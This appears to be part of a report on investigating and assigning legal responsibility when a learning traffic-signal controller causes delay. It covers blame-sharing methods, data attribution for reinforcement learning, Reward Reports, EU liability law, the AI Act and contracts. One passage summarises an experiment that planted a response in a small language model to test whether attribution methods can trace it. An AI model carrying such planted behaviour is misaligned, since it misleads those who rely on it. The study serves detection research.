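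Weekly retraining does no harm when the feed is correct from the start, so bad data made the policy worse. An investigator who looked only at the runs that change only week six would probably blame the designer, because restoring the original policy saves 30 seconds, while correcting the feed saves 12. Those runs are still useful for the repair. If the supplier restores the old detection zone but nobody restores the old policy, drivers will still wait 68 seconds until retraining on good data undoes the damage.

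The alarm run is the least reliable because it assumes that the engineer would have found the camera fault within four days. Investigators can't tell from logs what someone would have found by looking into an alarm.

Any run that includes retraining also depends on chance. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, trained a small language model three times with identical settings to give a planted response. The three resulting models gave that response to 100, 40 and 70 per cent of test prompts. If ten repeats of the as-it-happened run range from 70 to 92 seconds, an investigator who ran it only once could have reported either extreme.

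### Dividing the blame

Correcting the feed would have saved 40 seconds of delay, acting on the alarm 40, and switching off retraining 30. These add up to 110 seconds, although delay rose by only 40, because each figure counts seconds that another change would also have saved. The figures show how much delay each change would have prevented, but investigators cannot use them to divide the increase among the causes.

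The Shapley value, a method from game theory, does produce shares that add up. Start with a junction without faults and add the three faults one at a time, noting how much delay each adds on arrival. Then repeat this for all six possible orders and take the average. For fault i, this is

share(i) = Σ w(S) [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],  w(S) = |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!

Here S is a set of faults already present, |S| is their number, v(S) is the extra delay they cause together, and n is the total number of faults. The wrong feed adds no delay if the engineer acts on the alarm. If the engineer ignores the alarm, the feed adds 10 seconds with retraining off and 40 seconds with retraining on. Over the six orders it adds 0, 0, 0, 10, 40 and 40 seconds, an average of 15.

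*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) restates a proof that the Shapley value is the only method with three properties: the shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, and a larger contribution never earns a smaller share. The paper also covers the Banzhaf index, which gives every set S the same weight. The index gives the same shares as the Shapley value when there are two parties, but when there are more, its shares may not add up to the whole.

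| Method | Supplier (feed) | Designer (retraining) | Operator (alarm) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 15 s | 10 s | 15 s | 40 s |
| Banzhaf index | 12.5 s | 7.5 s | 12.5 s | 32.5 s |
| Shapley value, treating the ignored alarm as given | 25 s | 15 s | – | 40 s |
| Everything to whoever changed something that Monday | 40 s | 0 s | 0 s | 40 s |

The supplier's share of the 40 seconds is 37.5 per cent by the Shapley value, 62.5 per cent if the alarm is left out, and 100 per cent if only Monday's change counts. The share also depends on who the parties are. If the operator had set up the retraining itself, dividing the 40 seconds between the two parties instead of among the three faults would give the supplier and the operator half each.

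Chance in retraining matters much less here. If the true delay in week six were 70 or 92 seconds instead of 80, the supplier's Shapley share would stay between 36 and 39 per cent, so better simulation won't settle an argument about shares. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes several other methods, including a Shapley-based one that would suit traffic poorly because it assumes deterministic outcomes. The city can repair the junction without any of these methods. It needs shares only if somebody has to pay, and the parties would agree on a method more easily before they know whom it favours.

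### Tracing learned behaviour to training data

In the incident, the supplier's log pointed to the camera. Without such a clue, investigators might try to trace the policy's behaviour back to the data that produced it, which is called data attribution. Researchers developed this method for models that learn from a fixed dataset, whereas a controller's decisions affect the data it learns from.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, present what they describe as the first study of data attribution for online reinforcement learning. They avoid the circularity by examining one round of training at a time, during which the data are fixed. Each record in the round gets the score

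score(i) = Σ ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, i)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the objective that PPO maximises in training, and f is the behaviour under investigation. At the junction, f could be the log probability of keeping the main road green while five cars wait on the side road. Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the quantity most quickly. A record gets a positive score if training on it pushes the weights in a direction that also strengthens the behaviour. The sum covers the steps of the round that used the record.

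The team tested the method on games, simulated robots and simulated motorway driving. The most harmful records tended to have a wrong advantage estimate, which is the program's estimate of how much better an action was than its usual behaviour in that situation. In one navigation task, for instance, the program rated moves away from the goal as better than usual. Removing harmful records in every round let the program match ordinary training in 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds, while removing records at random made training worse.

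The shortened camera zone would cause errors of this kind because it makes a long red on the side road look better than it is. The method can pick out a few misleading records among many sound ones, but it scores records against a reference made from the same round's data, and a camera that undercounts every long queue would distort that reference too. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores lack a clear counterfactual interpretation, so a high score does not show that the behaviour would have been different without the record.

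*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces a record's influence through later rounds of training. In a simulated lunar landing, some records that looked harmful at first helped in the long run, and some that looked helpful did harm. The team tested its influence scores by removing data and retraining, over two rounds on two simulated walking robots. The rank correlations between the scores and the results were 0.19 and 0.22, against 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, an older method. A correlation of 0.2 still accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in rank.

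Their scores were almost the same whether or not they allowed for the policy's effect on later data. Two rounds leave little time for that effect to build up, so this result doesn't contradict Rege's proof that the effect can reverse the answer. A controller that retrains every week while drivers change their routes could behave quite differently.

Nautiyal's experiment, which planted a response with a known cause, gives more reason for caution. Methods that looked for the training steps behind the response did more than four times as well as chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size alone, ignoring the response, did as well or better in two of three runs. The methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned a lot, whatever it was learning. Results for individual records changed from run to run. This is one researcher's work on one small model, but investigators could make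 the same mistake at a junction, where the busiest peak might rank high for any behaviour because the policy changed most then.

Removing the suspect data and retraining gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, this reduced the response by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while removing the same amount of other data changed nothing. For a signal controller, investigators would therefore do best to use attribution to list the suspect data, then test that list by retraining repeatedly without the data. In the side-road incident, investigators already knew which data to suspect, so they could skip attribution.

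### Reward Reports

Logs show what a system did but rarely why somebody set it up that way. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a document that the system's owners keep updating for as long as the system runs. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, its goals, the institutions and people it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance. Among other things, the owners state how they measure the reward, whether that measure has changed, how often they retrain each part, and what events should trigger a review. A changelog gives the date and reason for each update.

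In a hypothetical example, a learned policy recommends lanes and accelerations to self-driving cars near a Californian freeway exit to smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Caltrans, the state's transportation department, meets the cities of Berkeley and Oakland about every six weeks and then retrains the policy. In April 2021, Caltrans officials report that the controller holds up diesel vehicles. They start to measure diesel traffic separately but don't change the controller, since accidents and complaints have not increased. In May they note that far fewer diesel vehicles are using the exit. In June, residents of nearby Emeryville complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, and the officials go back through the changelog and connect the complaints to the earlier diesel observations.

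The changelog made the cause easy to trace, but it had contained the warning for ten weeks, so the example resembles the ignored alarm. One section also dates the first note about diesel vehicles to version 0.3, while the changelog has it in version 0.4, a small inconsistency of the kind investigators find in real records. Because Gilbert and colleagues made up the events, the example demonstrates the format but does not show whether a busy agency would keep such a record up to date.

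In the side-road incident, a Reward Report would mainly show what each party knew and had agreed to do. If it stated that both the inputs and the reward depended on a 60-metre camera zone, the designer had disclosed the weakness, and investigators would need to find out whether the operator had told the supplier. If it required a check of the feed before each retraining, somebody skipped the check, and if it didn't, the fault lies in the design of the retraining. The report could not provide the delays in the simulated runs, which depend on the logs and the stored policies. Nor would it mention the new camera zone, because the supplier told nobody about it, so investigators would still have to notice that the count never went above five.

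## Who is legally responsible when a learning controller causes harm?

An investigation can show which decisions would have prevented the harm, but someone still has to decide who pays for it. If the controller has changed its own rule since delivery, holding anyone responsible may not be fair.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), gives the best-known argument that a learning machine may cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He assumes that people are responsible only for what they can control. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the results, and otherwise the manufacturer is. A learning machine changes its rules in use, so nobody can predict its behavior from the manual, and neither party has enough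 control to be responsible. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they cause.

In one of Matthias's examples, which is close to traffic control, a lift in an office tower uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that nobody could have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error must make errors, so they are a feature of the system and not merely a flaw in the product.

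One can reply to Matthias that people still make the choices around the machine. Somebody decided to release the controller, to let it learn in service instead of freezing it, to install each new version, and to watch the alarms or ignore them. Even if nobody could have predicted which red light would last too long, a designer could have capped the length of every red light. Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, accepting that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls that a different point, and adds that there might have been no safe alternative to sell.

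Traffic signals usually have a safer alternative, such as a frozen policy or actuated control. Matthias also treats learning in service as an inseparable part of reinforcement learning, whereas the team on Interstate 24 trained its policy in a simulator and tested each release. The responsibility gap is much narrower for signals than his argument suggests. Some of it remains, because a designer may test carefully, an operator may act on every alarm, and harm may still occur that neither had reason to expect. It would be hard to blame anyone for that harm, but the law can require someone to pay compensation without finding them at fault.

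### Liability without fault in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product, including cloud software. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and an injured person would normally sue under that national law. Those laws may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, except on a few points the Directive leaves open.

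As first printed, the Directive applied to products marketed after 9 December 2026, while the old law continued only for those marketed before that date. A controller first supplied on 9 December would have fallen under neither. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by making the Directive apply from 9 December. Controllers already in service, like those in Sibiu, stay under the old law unless they change substantially.

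A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns safety, not fitness for use, so a controller that causes long delays could perform badly without being defective. When courts judge safety, they must consider whether the product can keep learning after sale.

Courts use the recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, to help interpret it. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The recital directly contradicts Matthias's conclusion, at least for manufacturers and the kinds of harm the Directive covers. It also goes further than his footnote, because a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every danger in the manual.

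### Control after the sale

Manufacturers have traditionally been able to argue that a product was sound when it left them and became defective later. The Directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, whether or not it does. A designer whose software retrains the policy every Sunday is therefore as responsible for the policy in week six as for the original.

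The position changes if the city retrains the policy itself. A city that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
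- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or raises the level of risk.

Retraining on a month of new counts might meet neither condition, but adding a reward term that shortens pedestrians' green time could easily meet both. A city that develops a controller for its own use can also count as the manufacturer, although the Directive covers only products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 26 extends the idea of commercial activity to products made for publicly funded services, so an in-house controller is probably covered, but a court would have to confirm this.

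Under Recital 40, a product substantially modified by continuous learning counts as newly put into service when the modification happens, so the ten-year period after which claims expire starts again. A controller installed in 2025 could also plausibly come under the new Directive if it learns a substantially different and riskier policy in 2027. A designer can make this less likely by including such changes in the first risk assessment, but that would not excuse the designer from paying for harm the changes cause.

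One remaining defence comes close to Matthias's argument. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the manufacturer knew. A designer would therefore have to show that no available test would have revealed the defect, which is much harder than showing that nobody could forecast the policy. Published work already describes misleading rewards, policies that forget and drivers who change route. Member states may keep existing rules that remove this defence, but may introduce new ones only for specific types of product, so liability for the same controller could differ between countries.

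### Whether a data feed is part of the product

Information is not a product under the Directive, so a table of vehicle counts cannot itself be legally defective. A continuous data feed, however, can be a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product could not perform one of its functions. A related service counts as a component of the product when it is within the manufacturer's control. Recital 17 gives the example of the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A camera feed to an adaptive controller seems to be a related service too, because the controller cannot adapt without it, even if it can still run a fixed plan.

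The designer is liable for a defect that the feed causes if the designer connected the feed, agreed to its connection or presented it as part of the system. The supplier can be liable too. Merely making it technically possible to connect a feed, or recommending certain brands, does not count as agreement.

If the city bought the feed separately and connected it without the designer's consent, the feed is outside the designer's control. Recital 36 allows a claim against the maker of a component that somebody else integrated, but only if the component is itself a product. A stream of counts is more naturally classed as a service, so the supplier may owe nothing under the Directive, though it may still be liable under its contract or the national law of negligence.

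The designer might still be liable. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the controller, and a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective. By the same reasoning, a controller that treats every missing reading as an empty road might be defective even if the designer did not cause the data loss.

### What an injured person has to prove

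A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. This could be nearly impossible for an outsider when the system is a neural network. The Directive makes it easier in two ways.

First, a claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. This can include documents that the defendant has to compile for the purpose, such as a list of how each version of the policy treated the side road. Courts must protect trade secrets, which they can do by restricting who sees the evidence. If the defendant fails to disclose what it should, the court presumes that the product was defective. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the claimant sues the designer but the city holds the signal logs, access to them depends on national law, because the Directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties.

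Second, courts must presume some facts unless the defendant disproves them. They presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. They presume the causal link if the damage is typical of the defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the link is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a reason for such difficulty, and claimants do not have to explain how the system works internally.

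These rules shift much of the technical work onto the designer. If a cyclist were hurt at the side road, the designer might have to rerun six weeks of traffic in a simulator to show that its policy made no difference, while the cyclist would not have to run the simulation. The designer could do this only if somebody had kept the old policies and the raw data.

### Delay without injury

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and only natural persons can claim. According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury or damage to property, does not by itself create liability.

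The Directive therefore does not provide compensation for time lost in a queue. A driver injured by a defective signal can recover wages lost because of the injury, but a driver cannot recover wages lost only by waiting at a red light. National law might still allow a claim on other grounds, but many legal systems are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss outside a contract, partly because the number of claims could be enormous.

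Matthias's executive, left on the 34th floor by a learning lift, would therefore also get no compensation under the Directive. He would have no better claim if the lift had run a hand-written program, so the legal gap for delay predates learning machines.

### Is a signal optimiser a safety component?

Unlike product liability, the EU's AI Act imposes duties before anything goes wrong, and most of them apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. According to the National Law Review, the duties for systems on that list were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

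The same law rewrote the definition of a safety component. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, gives the new wording. A component now qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

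A vendor has a good argument that its optimiser falls outside this definition. Most learning controllers are meant to shorten queues, and recital 7 of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), excludes systems intended solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency from those with a safety function. At a signalled junction, the conflict monitor and the fixed clearance times prevent collisions, and the optimiser cannot alter either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, also support this argument. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises their test as whether the system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure by controlling risks of physical harm. The Commission has also noted proposals to extend this category to systems that keep infrastructure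 reliable and running. These proposals would be largely unnecessary if the category already covered such systems.

The opposing argument relies on the second half of the definition, under which a component can qualify if its failure endangers people. It doesn't need to have a safety function as Recital 7 explains the term. *AI Act*, PubAffairs Bruxelles' notice of the political agreement in May, describes the exemption for optimising functions as applying only if their failure creates no health or safety risks. Signal timing can create such risks even without conflicting greens, as the near misses during one phase in Doha suggest. A controller that can choose such a phase at night might do so when the phase is unsafe.

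I think the vendor has the better case that its controller is not high-risk if the controller only adjusts green times between fixed limits. The case is much weaker if the controller also decides which movements run together or how long the all-red lasts. It is weaker still if a city buys the controller partly to reduce crashes, because safety is then part of the controller's intended purpose. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission looks at sales material as well as manuals, and that a disclaimer does not help a provider whose marketing encourages a high-risk use. Advertising "safer junctions" may therefore make the controller high-risk. Human review does not change the classification, even if experts approve each day's timing plan. The guidelines are a draft and do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

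The answer also affects compensation. If the Act requires a controller to keep logs and the controller cannot, a court hearing a claim under the Product Liability Directive must presume it is defective.

### Duties for a controller that keeps learning

The AI Act calls the designer the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Public authorities can be either. For a high-risk controller, the Act as adopted in 2024 would impose the following duties.

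Article 15 requires a provider whose system keeps learning in service to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A controller that learns demand from departures clearly creates this risk. It is less clear whether the rule applies when drivers change route in response to the signals, because the traffic counts are then accurate, even though the controller helped to produce them.

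Before releasing a road traffic system, the provider has to assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, without involving an outside body. A later substantial modification requires a new assessment, but Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. This favours controllers that learn only a few numbers, because the provider can document the limits of each number in advance.

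The system also has to record events automatically, and the deployer has to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. That minimum would cover the six-week failure at the side road but not a controller that gradually neglected a road over two years, so a city should keep its logs for longer than the Act requires. Deployers also have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Where they control the input data, they have to ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A city that buys its own camera feed would take on a duty that the supplier does not have.

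Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, but within ten days if somebody has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text includes deaths and serious harm to health that a malfunction leads to "directly or indirectly". Disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is serious and irreversible. Even a month of congestion would probably not qualify, because congestion nearly always clears.

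### Public authorities in the United States and England

In the United States, people can sue a state or city only as far as that state's law allows. In *Weiss v. Fote* (1960), New York's highest court considered a claim about a traffic signal's clearance interval, a setting that a controller might choose. People injured in a collision in Buffalo argued that the interval was too short, and a jury agreed. The court dismissed the claim because the city's safety board had studied the junction and a jury should not replace the board's reasonable judgement with its own. The city would have lost its protection if it had adopted the plan without adequate study or without a reasonable basis. The court also held that a city has a continuing duty to review its plan in light of how the plan works in practice.

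This protection, often called design immunity, fits a frozen policy fairly well, because the public body approved the same policy that runs on the street. With online learning, the body has approved only a method of changing the timings, and nobody has studied the timings in force when a crash happens. A city could answer that it studied the limits within which the controller learns. No court appears to have decided the point.

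Immunity can also expire. In *Baldwin v. State of California* (1972), about a crash at a junction without a left-turn lane, California's supreme court held that an approved design does not protect the state for ever if changed conditions have made the design dangerous. Under this reasoning, distribution shift matters legally too, and a city whose own alarm shows that traffic has changed would find it hard to deny that it knew.

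Public bodies usually have less immunity for maintenance than for design. In Texas, for example, a public body is generally immune from claims about a malfunctioning signal, but not if it fails to fix the malfunction within a reasonable time after notice. Under such a rule, it would matter a great deal that the engineer closed the alarm at the side road, because the alarm could count as notice. The city's lawyers might argue that the signal never malfunctioned, since it was applying its policy as designed.

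In English law, by contrast, a council is generally not liable in negligence for failing to make a road safer, but it can be liable for making the road more dangerous. In *Gorringe v Calderdale* (2004), the House of Lords rejected a claim that a council should have painted a warning on the road before a crest. In *Yetkin v Mahmood* (2010), a car hit a woman at a London crossing while the pedestrian light was red. The council had planted shrubs in the central reservation that blocked her view. The Court of Appeal held the council liable but reduced her damages by 75 per cent because she was also at fault.

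*Yetkin* concerned the shrubs, not the signals, so it is only a guide. It suggests that a council is more exposed to liability if it installs a controller that later creates a hazard than if it leaves an outdated timing plan in place. That gives councils a reason to keep old plans, even though those also cause harm. The new EU Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, where product liability still follows a 1987 act based on the previous directive.

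### A crash, a blocked ambulance and a month of congestion

All three cases can use the side road from the previous investigation, with the same shortened camera zone, weekly retraining and closed alarm. We assume that the junction is in the EU, the new Directive applies, and the designer had agreed to the use of the feed.

In the first case, a driver waits four minutes at the side road late at night, decides the light is broken, enters on red and hits a cyclist. The driver is at fault, and their insurer would normally pay first. The cyclist could also claim against the designer, and perhaps the supplier, but would have to persuade a court that such a long red made the controller unsafe. The designer would reply that the signal was safe for anyone who obeyed it. The cyclist could point to evidence that longer side-street greens reduce red-light running, which makes the driver's behaviour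 foreseeable. I expect this to be the hardest part of the claim.

If the cyclist's claim succeeds, the designer owes the full amount, because under the Directive neither the driver's offence nor the closed alarm reduces the designer's liability to the victim. The driver, if also injured, could lose some or all of any compensation because they ignored the red light. The city can be liable only under national rules on public authorities, and the closed alarm would be the strongest evidence against it.

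In the second case, the queue on the side road traps an ambulance for six minutes, and the patient dies. The ambulance can pass a red light, but it can't get through a lane of cars that have no room to move. Death is compensable, so the delay matters here as a cause of harm. The family has to show that the defect caused the queue, that the queue made the ambulance late, and that the late arrival caused the death. The presumptions could help with the first of these, which depends on how the controller works, but a doctor might still show that the patient would have died anyway.

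The designer's legal position would be much worse if it had sold an emergency-priority function that failed to clear the queue. That function exists to prevent harm, so its failure counts towards a finding of defect, and the function would almost certainly be a safety component under the AI Act. If the city chose to buy the controller without such a function, the family's main complaint would be about that choice, and American design immunity or the English rule on omissions could protect the city.

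In the third case, nobody is hurt, but vehicles on the side road wait 42 seconds longer than before for a month. If 3,000 vehicles use the road each day, they lose about 1,050 hours in total. A commuter who passes once on each of 22 working days loses about 15 minutes. Nobody can recover this loss under the Directive, and even if the law allowed it, few people would sue over a quarter of an hour. Matthias observes that society collectively bears the loss when an accident is nobody's fault. The same happens with congestion, even when the records show who was at fault. Only the city is likely to have a claim worth bringing, and it needs a contract to bring it.

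### What contracts can settle

The Directive forbids any contract clause that limits or excludes liability towards the injured person. Where several parties are liable, the victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them. The contract matters afterwards, when the party that paid tries to recover some of the money from the others.

Suppose a court awards the cyclist €400,000 and the designer pays it. If the three parties had agreed to use the Shapley shares from the previous investigation, the designer would bear €100,000 and recover €150,000 each from the supplier and the operator. Without such an agreement, the Directive lets the designer recover only from others who are liable under it, which could include the supplier but not a city that merely runs the signals. A maker of software components that counts as a small enterprise can also agree with the designer in advance that the designer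 will not seek to recover money from it. A designer that has signed such a waiver may try to recover more from the city, so a city has reason to find out whether its designer has signed one.

Cities usually sign separate contracts with the designer and the data supplier, so those two have no agreement with each other. A three-party contract, or matching terms in both contracts, avoids this. The following terms are examples.

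| Subject | Possible term | Party that bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Average delay may not exceed that of a freshly prepared fixed plan, simulated with the same arrivals, by more than 5% over a month | Designer |
| Changes to the feed | The supplier pays for investigation and retraining after any change it did not announce | Supplier |
| Alarms | The operator investigates within three working days, or loses its claim for delay after that date | Operator |
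| New versions | No retrained policy goes into service until the operator has approved its test results | Designer if it skips the approval, operator if it approves a failed test |
| Records | The designer keeps every policy version and the city keeps raw data and logs, each for five years and open to the others | Whoever cannot produce the records |
| Compensation to injured people | The parties divide it by a named method, with a named expert to run the simulations | All three, by share |

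The delay term is the most valuable to a city because no other rule makes anybody pay for congestion, but it is also the easiest to get wrong. If the contract measures average delay at the junction, the designer has a financial reason to produce a controller that neglects the side road or moves queues to the next junction. A payment is a proxy reward for a company, much as a queue count is for a controller, so the contract should also limit the longest wait on each approach and measure journey times on the surrounding streets.

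Contracts can also shift too much risk onto one party. A city might demand that the designer pay for every failure, including those caused by a feed the city chose or alarms it ignored. The designer would then raise its price or refuse to share its records, and the city's own staff would have less reason to act on an alarm. It makes more sense to assign each risk to the party that can prevent it most cheaply. For the camera zone, that party was the supplier, which could have prevented six weeks of delay by telling the others about the change.
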